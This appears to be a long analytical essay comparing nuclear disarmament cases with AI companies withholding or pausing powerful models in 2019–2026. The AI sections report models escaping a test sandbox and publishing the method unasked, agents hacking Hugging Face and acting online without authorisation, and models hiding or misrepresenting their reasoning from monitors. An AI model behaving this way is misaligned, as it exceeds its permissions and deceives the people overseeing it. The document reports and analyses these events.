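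When Gaddafi promised in 2003 to give up his weapons programmes, he expected better relations to last, but the governments that had welcomed his promise helped to overthrow him in 2011. There is no sign that anyone had planned the intervention when he made the promise. The mustard gas Libya still had did not deter anyone. A nuclear weapon might have kept NATO out, but Libya's programme was going so badly that it probably could not have built one by then.

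### Iraq

After driving Iraqi forces out of Kuwait in 1991, the United States and its allies left Saddam Hussein in power. The Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical, biological and nuclear programmes and its longer-range missiles, and to let inspectors destroy them. Iraq declared only part of what it had. That summer it secretly destroyed much of the rest, hoping inspectors would never learn it had existed, and kept too few records to prove what it had destroyed.

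Hussein Kamel, the son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had given Iraq's centrifuge engineers 45 days to build a machine, was in charge of these weapons. He fled to Jordan in August 1995 and told inspectors that Iraq had destroyed them all, which appears to have been true. But his defection also led Iraq to hand over many hidden documents and admit more about its biological weapons. Iraq had denied having biological weapons until that year, so inspectors had good reason to ask what else it was hiding.

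In January 2003 Hans Blix, the chief inspector for chemical and biological weapons, described an Iraqi air force document indicating that Iraq had dropped about 6,500 fewer chemical bombs in its war with Iran than it had claimed. The missing bombs could have held about 1,000 tonnes of poison. Iraq might have kept them, or its officials might have miscounted during the war and destroyed the rest in 1991.

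Suppose, with invented figures, that inspectors at first think it equally likely that Iraq is hiding weapons or that it destroyed them in secret. If Iraq is hiding them, its accounts are certain to have gaps. If it destroyed them in secret, the chance of gaps is still 90 per cent. Finding gaps should then raise the inspectors' estimate that Iraq is hiding weapons only from 50 to about 53 per cent. The gaps are weak evidence that Iraq is still armed, but they also leave Iraq with no convincing way to show that it has disarmed.

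The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003 and found no stockpiles, apart from old and mostly unusable chemical shells. Charles Duelfer, who led the American search, concluded in 2004 that Saddam had wanted to rebuild his weapons programmes once sanctions ended, and had wanted Iran to think that he might still have chemical weapons. It would have been hard for him to convince the United States that he had none without also revealing this to Iran.

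Like Iraq, South Africa had destroyed records, but other countries believed that it had disarmed. Inspectors could weigh its uranium and compare the amount with the output of a single known plant. Iraq's chemical weapons were harder to account for because it had made them in bulk from common ingredients and fired many of them. South Africa also answered questions freely after 1993, and had no enemy it wanted to keep uncertain about its weapons.

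### Iran's promise of June 2026

Iran has belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1970 and says its nuclear programme is peaceful. In 2015 it accepted strict limits on enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The United States left that agreement during Donald Trump's first term, and Iran then enriched more and cooperated less with inspectors, according to Veja's *A condição do Irã para permitir inspeções nucleares da ONU no país*. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. On 28 February 2026 they began a wider war with strikes that killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

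On 17 June Trump and the Iranian president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed a memorandum meant to end the war. In the official text, reproduced in Treene, Liptak and Salem's *US releases official agreement with Iran*, Iran "reaffirms that it shall not procure or develop nuclear weapons". "Reaffirms" is accurate because the treaty already obliged Iran not to acquire them, as the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons pointed out in ARY News' *US, Israel nukes brought no advantage in Mideast war talks* (2026).

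The memorandum's terms on enriched uranium were newer. At a minimum, Iran would dilute its stock on its own territory under IAEA supervision. The two governments left the schedule, and the question of whether Iran could go on enriching, to a final deal that they gave themselves 60 days to negotiate. Until then, Iran would keep its programme as it was, and the United States would impose no new sanctions and send no more forces to the region. The text set no date for inspectors to return.

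The United States and Iran soon gave different accounts of what Iran had promised. On 22 June Vice President J.D. Vance said that Iran would invite inspectors back, and called this "the first step in permanently ending a nuclear weapons programme in Iran", according to the South China Morning Post's *Iran agrees to invite IAEA inspectors back, says US* (2026). The same day, *Iran to continue IAEA cooperation under existing framework, SNSC decision* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet PressTV, reported that a government spokesman had denied that Iran had made any new commitment. Two days later an Iranian diplomat said that inspections of the nuclear sites would come only after a final deal, according to Yamaguchi and Gambrell's *Iranian diplomat says nuclear site inspections will only come after final deal* (2026).

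The agreement collapsed over attacks on shipping before anyone had tested its nuclear terms. NDTV's *Signing In Versailles To "It's Over* reports that an Iranian drone hit a cargo ship near the Strait of Hormuz on 25 June and the United States responded with air strikes. After attacks on three tankers in July, the United States withdrew its permission for Iranian oil sales and struck more than 80 targets. Trump declared the truce over on 8 July. Later that month, American forces hit an unfinished nuclear power plant at Darkhovin, according to The Indian Express' *Why did US-Iran ceasefire collapse?*. The 60 days ran out in August, and The Indian Express' *US-Iran war* reported that detailed nuclear talks had not begun.

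### Where inspection and talks stand

By the start of December 2026, Iran had shut inspectors out of Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, its main enrichment and uranium sites, for nearly a year and a half. They could visit only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. IAEA head Rafael Grossi told the Security Council on 28 October that the agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged plants since June 2025, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026).

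The International Atomic Energy Agency does not know what has happened to the 440.9 kilograms of uranium that Iran had enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. If enriched further, it could be enough for up to ten bombs. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, thinks about 200 kilograms of it, enough for four bombs at the same rate, are in deep tunnels near Isfahan. Satellites can show whether anyone is rebuilding a large plant, but they are much less useful for finding a stock of uranium that fits in a tunnel.

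Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said on 15 November that inspectors could not return until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met. He suspected that the IAEA wanted to see how well American weapons had worked. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that the United States and Israel have bombed the main sites again this year, but The Times of Israel's *US, European powers press Iran to end ‘stonewalling’ on nuclear site inspections* (2026) reports no major strikes on nuclear sites since June 2025. Either way, Iran has reason to fear that an inspector's report would help someone choose targets. Coe and Vaynman describe this conflict between inspection and secrecy.

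On 29 November, Mohammad Eslami, who runs Iran's nuclear agency, added another condition, refusing inspections until the IAEA condemns the attacks (Rahman, 2026, *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*). Britain, France, Germany and the United States say nothing technical prevents the inspectors from going in.

Qatar has proposed a two-day exchange between the United States and Iran. The United States would lift its naval blockade and release some frozen money while Iran admitted inspectors to the bombed sites, and the Strait of Hormuz would reopen the next day (Croucher, *Trump says no Iran deal*, 2026). Each side would at least get something at once. But Trump said "we're not looking for an agreement", and an Iranian spokesman refused to discuss the nuclear programme until the war and the blockade end (India TV News, *Trump rules out deal with Iran*). Qatari officials said on 1 December that they were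 still passing messages between the two sides (The Times of Israel, *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock*, 2026).

### Stopping without closing the option

In *Never Say Never Again* (*International Security*, 2002), the Israeli scholar and former official Ariel Levite counted nearly twenty countries that had moved towards nuclear weapons since 1945 and then turned back. He called this "nuclear reversal" and added that a country could reverse course without completely abandoning its nuclear ambitions.

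Many of these countries hedged, which Levite defined as keeping, or appearing to keep, the means to build a bomb within several weeks to a few years. Japan was his clearest example because it has advanced nuclear plants, a large stock of plutonium and an American promise of protection that it might one day doubt.

A country can keep open the option of building nuclear weapons after formally promising not to. Switzerland ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1977 but kept a government committee on nuclear weapons questions until 1988. Brazil and Argentina ended their rivalry and agreed in 1991 to inspect each other's nuclear facilities, and Brazil still enriches uranium for its reactors. It is often hard to say when such a country has stopped, because officials may let a programme run down over many years without deciding to end it.

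Levite's definition also covers Saddam, who in his last years in power had almost nothing left of his weapons programmes but wanted Iran to think otherwise. Iran came much closer to having a real option to build a nuclear weapon. Its stock of enriched uranium gave it something to bargain with, but also helped persuade Israel and the United States to bomb the country.

Saudi Arabia may be starting to hedge. In July 2026 it signed a nuclear agreement with the United States that could lead to an enrichment plant on Saudi soil, according to an Associated Press (AP) report carried by WTOP. The agreement does not require Saudi Arabia to accept the Additional Protocol, which allows wider IAEA inspections. The crown prince has suggested that he would seek a bomb if Iran got one. Rosemary Kelanic of the think tank Defense Priorities told the AP that enrichment could help the kingdom extract new security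 guarantees from Washington by threatening to build a weapon. The neighbouring United Arab Emirates made its own agreement without seeking enrichment.

### Whether disarming invites attack

Foreign forces attacked four of the five countries in the table. These cases are weaker evidence that a government should never disarm than they seem, because people remember them for ending in war. Sweden, Switzerland, South Korea, Taiwan, Brazil and Argentina all gave up nuclear programmes or serious plans for them, and no foreign power has invaded any of them since.

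Those six are not a fair sample either. South Korea is allied with the United States, Taiwan has had American help, and nobody seemed likely to invade Brazil. Safe countries find it easier to renounce a weapon, so their later safety does not show that renouncing it was harmless.

Kazakhstan is a closer comparison with Ukraine. It also inherited more than 1,000 Soviet warheads, sent them to Russia and received the same assurances in December 1994. It has a long border with Russia and a large Russian minority, but Russia has not invaded it, so giving up the warheads cannot fully explain Russia's invasion of Ukraine. However, Kazakhstan stayed on better terms with Moscow and may have needed a deterrent less.

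The other wars don't support this lesson well. The United States invaded Iraq claiming that Iraq still had weapons of mass destruction. Iran was enriching uranium to near weapons grade when the bombing began and made its new promise a year later. Libya gave up a programme that was unlikely to produce a bomb before the 2011 war.

Continuing a weapons programme is also risky, because enemies may attack to stop a country from finishing a bomb. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country that stops has a 15 per cent chance of suffering a major attack over the next twenty years. If it continues, it has a 12 per cent chance while it is building the bomb and a 5 per cent chance afterwards, or about 16 per cent in all, so stopping is slightly safer. A country that already has working bombs faces only the 5 per cent risk, which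 would triple if it disarmed. The same advice therefore cannot suit both Libya in 2003, which had no bomb, and a country with a finished arsenal.

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons drew the opposite lesson from the war with Iran. Its director, Melissa Parke, said in June that two nuclear powers had attacked a country without nuclear weapons and been forced to stop. They had started again within weeks. She was right that American and Israeli bombing did not make Iran give in, but Iran might reasonably reply that nobody has bombed North Korea since it tested a nuclear weapon.

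The experiences of Ukraine and Libya support a narrower lesson. A government that disarms in exchange for promises should ask what the other side would lose by breaking them, since the commitment problem applies to protectors as well as to the country that disarms. Russia lost a great deal by invading Ukraine, but almost none of that loss was due to the terms of the Budapest Memorandum.

### The nuclear powers at Shenzhen

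Only South Africa has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. On 19 November 2026 Trump met Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen, China, after pressing for talks on what he called denuclearisation. "Once you have the nuclear weapons, it's very hard to not have them," Trump said afterwards. The cautious wording of the leaders' joint declaration reflects the same difficulty, according to *From declaration to feasibility*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations.

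Trump, Xi and Putin repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should fight one. They agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, but set no date for it. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they announced no talks on reducing their arsenals, and Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, had expired in February.

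De Klerk could dismantle South Africa's six bombs unilaterally because no nuclear-armed rival could take advantage. Each of the three leaders at Shenzhen would have to trust two rivals to disarm as well, and none of them could rule out the race to rebuild that Schelling feared. They also disagree about who should disarm first. China has far fewer warheads than the other two and has long argued that they should make the first cuts, while American officials cite the growth of China's arsenal as a reason to include it in any new treaty.

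ECFR suggests beginning with an agreement to give notice of missile launches, which would not require anyone to give up a weapon. Russia already has such agreements with the United States and China. China has refused to make new ones, but it warned the United States and other countries before it tested long-range missiles over the Pacific in 2024 and 2026.

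## AI models held back by their makers

An AI company has to decide whether to hold back a dangerous technology each time it finishes a powerful model. The model is a large file of numbers, called weights. The company can keep the file on its own computers and let customers use the model over the internet, which lets it monitor them and cut them off. It can publish the weights, as makers of open-weight models do, but then it can't recall the copies. It can also keep the model from everyone outside the company.

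### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write passable news stories. The company withheld the full version because it feared that people would use the model to spread false information, and released progressively larger versions over the following months. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, counts 264 days between the announcement and the release of the full model in November.

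By then OpenAI was no longer the only group with a model of this size. In August two graduate students at Brown University had released one they built from published research. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, the feared harms never appeared, probably in part because alternatives were already available. Some researchers had considered the decision to hold the model back a wise precaution, while others had considered it a publicity stunt. The engineer Chip Huyen said at the time that the staged release was not very useful, because the work was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent.

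For the next seven years companies mostly tested their models, added safeguards and released them.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it generally. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing programs that exploit them. Anthropic feared that criminals would use it to break into computers before anyone could fix the flaws.

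Anthropic offered much more evidence of danger than OpenAI had in 2019. Its model found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any computer running the system, and people had missed it for 27 years. The 1,000 runs that found this flaw and several others cost $20,000 in computing. In a test on the part of the Firefox browser that runs programs from websites, the model produced a working attack 72 per cent of the time, compared with less than 1 per cent for Anthropic's previous best model. But Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* points out that this test left out the browser's other defences, and that most of the successes relied on two flaws that had already been fixed.

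Anthropic also worried about what the model might do on its own. Researchers had asked an early version to break out of a closed test system and send one of them a message. It did so, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked.

Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software. Apple, Google, Microsoft and eight others worked with Anthropic directly. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. It planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model and then release models as capable as Mythos Preview, which it began to do in June.

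Two months is a short time for repairs on this scale. At the time of the announcement, 99 per cent of the flaws the model had found were still unfixed. Even after a company issues a fix, a hospital or a small factory may take months to install it, as the spread of WannaCry showed in 2017. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary on Anthropic, an unauthorised group also gained access to the model on the day of the announcement.

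### How long the lead lasted

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, about two weeks after Anthropic's announcement. In May the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that GPT-5.5 had completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company's network in three of ten runs. An earlier version of Mythos Preview had the same score. A newer version completed all the steps in six of ten runs, but with only ten runs each, the difference may be chance.

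OpenAI is very unlikely to have copied Mythos Preview in two weeks, since a model of this kind takes months to train. The two companies had been working in parallel, using similar methods and much the same published research. Anthropic's decision to withhold its model therefore did not delay OpenAI, and the announcement came too late to help OpenAI much.

Anthropic had Mythos for some time before announcing it. Tech Trenches quotes an October post by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that the company had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If the lead began in February, it had lasted less than three months when GPT-5.5 came out. It was even shorter if OpenAI had also kept its model for a while before releasing it.

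Open-weight models followed some months behind closed ones. Anyone with suitable computers can run them, and a skilled user can remove their safeguards. Commey reports that the British institute found in July 2026 that the best open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks. The lag had been six to ten months in tests from 2025. The research group Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind on average on its general capability index.

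If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, one would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. This estimate is rough because the institute's longer tests covered only a handful of simulated networks. The lag is also measured from release to release, so it excludes the time a company keeps a model to itself before releasing it.

### Whom withholding delays

Commey's model starts with a company that already has an AI model useful to both attackers and defenders. Withholding it delays only those who can't get an equivalent another way. A foreign intelligence service might steal the weights, train its own model on a hosted model's answers, buy access through an intermediary, or wait for a foreign release. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may be unable to do any of these.

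Commey therefore gives each group its own hazard rate. In his baseline, sophisticated attackers acquire a substitute at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70. At those rates, attackers wait an average of about 1.05 years and defenders about 1.43 years. The chance of having a substitute after a year is about 61% for attackers and 50% for defenders.

| | Sophisticated attackers | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
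| Acquisition rate per year | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Average wait if the company withholds | 1.05 years | 1.43 years |
| Chance of having a substitute after one year | 61 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Chance that only a release would have given them the model by then | 39 per cent | 50 per cent |

With these rates, withholding the model leaves attackers about four and a half months ahead of defenders on average, so a release adds more to defenders' abilities if the model is equally useful to both. If defenders find substitutes faster than attackers, a release adds more to attackers' abilities. For example, with rates of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, a release would add nearly four times as much to attackers' abilities as to defenders' after a year.

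Opportunistic attackers would misuse a freely available model but would never make the effort to steal or build one. Since their acquisition rate is close to zero, withholding the model stops nearly all of them, while releasing it gives them its full benefit. This is the best argument for withholding in Commey's model. Safeguards on an open-weight model can also deter these attackers, even though experts can remove the safeguards.

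Project Glasswing resembles what Commey calls a defender-first window, in which selected defenders get a model before the public does. They gain a head start only if they put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy protection at rate μ, attackers acquire a substitute at rate λ and the window lasts τ years, the chance of success is

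μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Commey's baseline sets μ at 2.5, which means defenders take just under five months on average. A two-month window, about as long as the gap between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the first public release of a model in its class, then has a 32 per cent chance of success. A one-year window would have a 70 per cent chance. Even an endless window would succeed only 72 per cent of the time, because attackers sometimes find a substitute first.

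Once Commey adds the other costs and benefits, the best option in his baseline is a defender-first window of about 1.7 years followed by open release with safeguards. He warns against treating that length as advice, because it is close to the two-year limit he had imposed. He also tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate open release with safeguards was best in 44 per cent of them, a defender-first window in 31 per cent, permanent control by the company in 18 per cent and release with minimal restrictions in 7 per cent. The share for permanent control ranged from 8 to 32 per cent, depending on how wide a range of assumptions he allowed.

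Nobody has measured the rates on which the calculation depends. The British institute's lag is the time between release dates, which may differ greatly from the time a particular group needs to obtain a model and put it to use. Commey also assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently, but a single release can reach everyone at once. In January 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model and six smaller versions for anyone to download. The calculation covers only harm that people do with a model, not harm that a model might do without instructions.

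Commey gives one example of restrictions that hindered a defender. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, found that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Its staff wanted help analysing more than 17,000 records of the attack, but commercial models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff instead used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model they could run themselves. A single incident doesn't show how often this happens.

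### What the companies keep

A company that holds back a model usually goes on using it, or at least keeps the means to finish it.

| Decision | What the company held back | What it kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | The full model, until November | The model, and its research on larger ones |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | General release, until June for its class | Its own use of the model, and use by selected organisations |
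| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The release planned for October | The base model, reportedly for further training |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | The start of its main training, until at least January | Smaller-scale research and its existing models |

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest example of the difference between withholding a technology and renouncing it. On 28 September The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the model's public release because it did not reliably stay within the limits it was given in internal tests. OpenAI reportedly kept the base model, the product of the first long stage of training, so it could try again without repeating that stage and had, in arms-control terms, a short breakout time.

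An unreleased model can still do harm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running on unreleased OpenAI models, in tests with reduced safeguards. Internal use can also help a company get further ahead. METR, which evaluates AI models, spent several weeks inside Anthropic and reported in November that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. According to Tech Trenches, METR thought that about 80 per cent of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI.

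Companies may also limit access for commercial reasons. Commey points out that selling monitored access protects a company's income whether or not it makes anyone safer. Withholding a model's weights is therefore weak evidence that the model is dangerous, though turning away paying customers is somewhat stronger evidence.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

Anthropic made a promise closer to a renunciation in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, which committed the company to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

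Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense to promise to stop alone while competitors raced ahead. Instead of that promise, the new policy committed the company to regular public reports on the risks.

Chris Painter of METR told Time the change suggested that methods of assessing and reducing the risks were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that without fixed thresholds the danger might grow gradually, with no single moment that alarmed people.

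The new condition may rarely apply. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI with Mythos Preview, one of its most striking advances, was a few months at most. The change also looks like an example of the commitment problem, since the promise was easy to make when dangerous models seemed far off and became harder to keep as they approached. But a company that sincerely believed that stopping while others continued would make the world less safe would also have dropped the promise, so outsiders cannot judge Anthropic's motives from the decision alone.

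Six months later Anthropic paused some training anyway. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company temporarily halted reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, after agents in test environments took unauthorised actions on the internet. Mills and Sabin (2026) report in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company had earlier said it would not need to pause if it followed its safeguards. A company can evidently pause without having promised to, at least when something has visibly gone wrong.

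### Whether to train new models at all

By November 2026, some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether their companies should build more powerful models. Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions for *AI employees sound alarm*. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some wanted to keep such models inside the companies permanently, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

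The employees worried mainly that the methods for controlling the models were failing. Researchers had relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, but sources told Mills that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Because the employees were anonymous, it is hard to know how common each view was.

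On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of pre-training, the first long stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Anthropic wanted to improve security and safety and that no incident had prompted the delay. Mynavi News (2026), in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, adds that the company will wait longer if the improvements are not good enough by then. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to help build more capable ones. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a wait of about 60 to 90 days after large advances.

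Outsiders can check little of this. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the company alone decides which research is exempt from the 14 days. But it notes that Anthropic mentioned the delay in the prospectus for its share sale in October. Lying to investors carries legal penalties, so the delay itself is probably real.

Amodei still rejects stopping AI development. In September, he argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. In the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he adds that he thinks it is possible to build AI safely, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also thinks a leading company can change how its rivals behave. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to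 tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies usually become more interested in the practice. But he acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the competition with China. He thinks that making very powerful AI safe would take many years of slower development, and that the American lead is much shorter than that. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate a slowdown on both sides. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing. He and Amodei therefore disagree more about whether to pause first and see how China responds than about what to do if China races ahead.

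On the same day, OpenAI came closer to a conditional renunciation. Its *People must remain in control of the future* says the company would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than surrender human control, and asks every leading developer to make the same commitment. The statement does not specify what would count as losing control or who would decide. OpenAI could therefore keep the promise while building more powerful models, as long as it believed people remained in charge.

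Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed a limit that is easier to measure. He wants developers to agree not to let their models' perplexity fall below certain levels until they can monitor the models better, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so lower figures are better. OpenAI tracks its logarithm, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. Below 0.8, the company saw large advances in mathematics and cybersecurity.

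A numerical limit would be harder to reinterpret than a promise to keep people in control. But the developers would have to agree on a common test, and someone would have to check for secret models. Pachocki also admitted that publishing the figures shows competitors where OpenAI stands. Rivals can learn from the figures roughly what new abilities to expect at each level, and that those abilities are achievable.

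### Guarding AI like uranium

Some people want governments to control access to dangerous AI, since companies cannot reliably promise to do so. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang drew on nuclear policy in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They proposed that governments keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue groups by tracking advanced AI chips much as they track nuclear material, protecting model weights from theft and requiring safeguards on the models themselves.

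They described a form of deterrence between rival states, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state seemed close to an overwhelming lead in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with spies and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by attacking its data centres. Because each state would expect this, it would have less reason to seek such a lead. A rival would not need powerful AI of its own to carry out the threat, as it would if the deterrent were a matching weapon.

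Critics object that software and ideas are much harder to guard than uranium. Inspectors can notice when uranium is missing, but copying a model's weights leaves the original untouched. Sabotage that destroys a data centre may also miss a copy of the weights stored elsewhere.

Research ideas need even less space, because researchers can develop many new methods with very few chips. This is one reason limits on AI research are so hard to verify. Pachocki expects a rush of basic advances in training methods as soon as 2027, partly because researchers in his field have often overlooked simple ideas for years. A state that watched only for large data centres could miss such an advance, or suspect one that had not happened and attack for no reason.

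Chips are the part of AI most like uranium, because they are scarce, physical and made by few companies. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 but recommended running it on at least 64 specialised chips, so many people who could download the model could not use it. Controlling chips can therefore limit who uses the largest models and slow the training of new ones. It does much less to limit the use of small models. In 2025 OpenAI published one that runs in 16 gigabytes of memory, which many home computers have.
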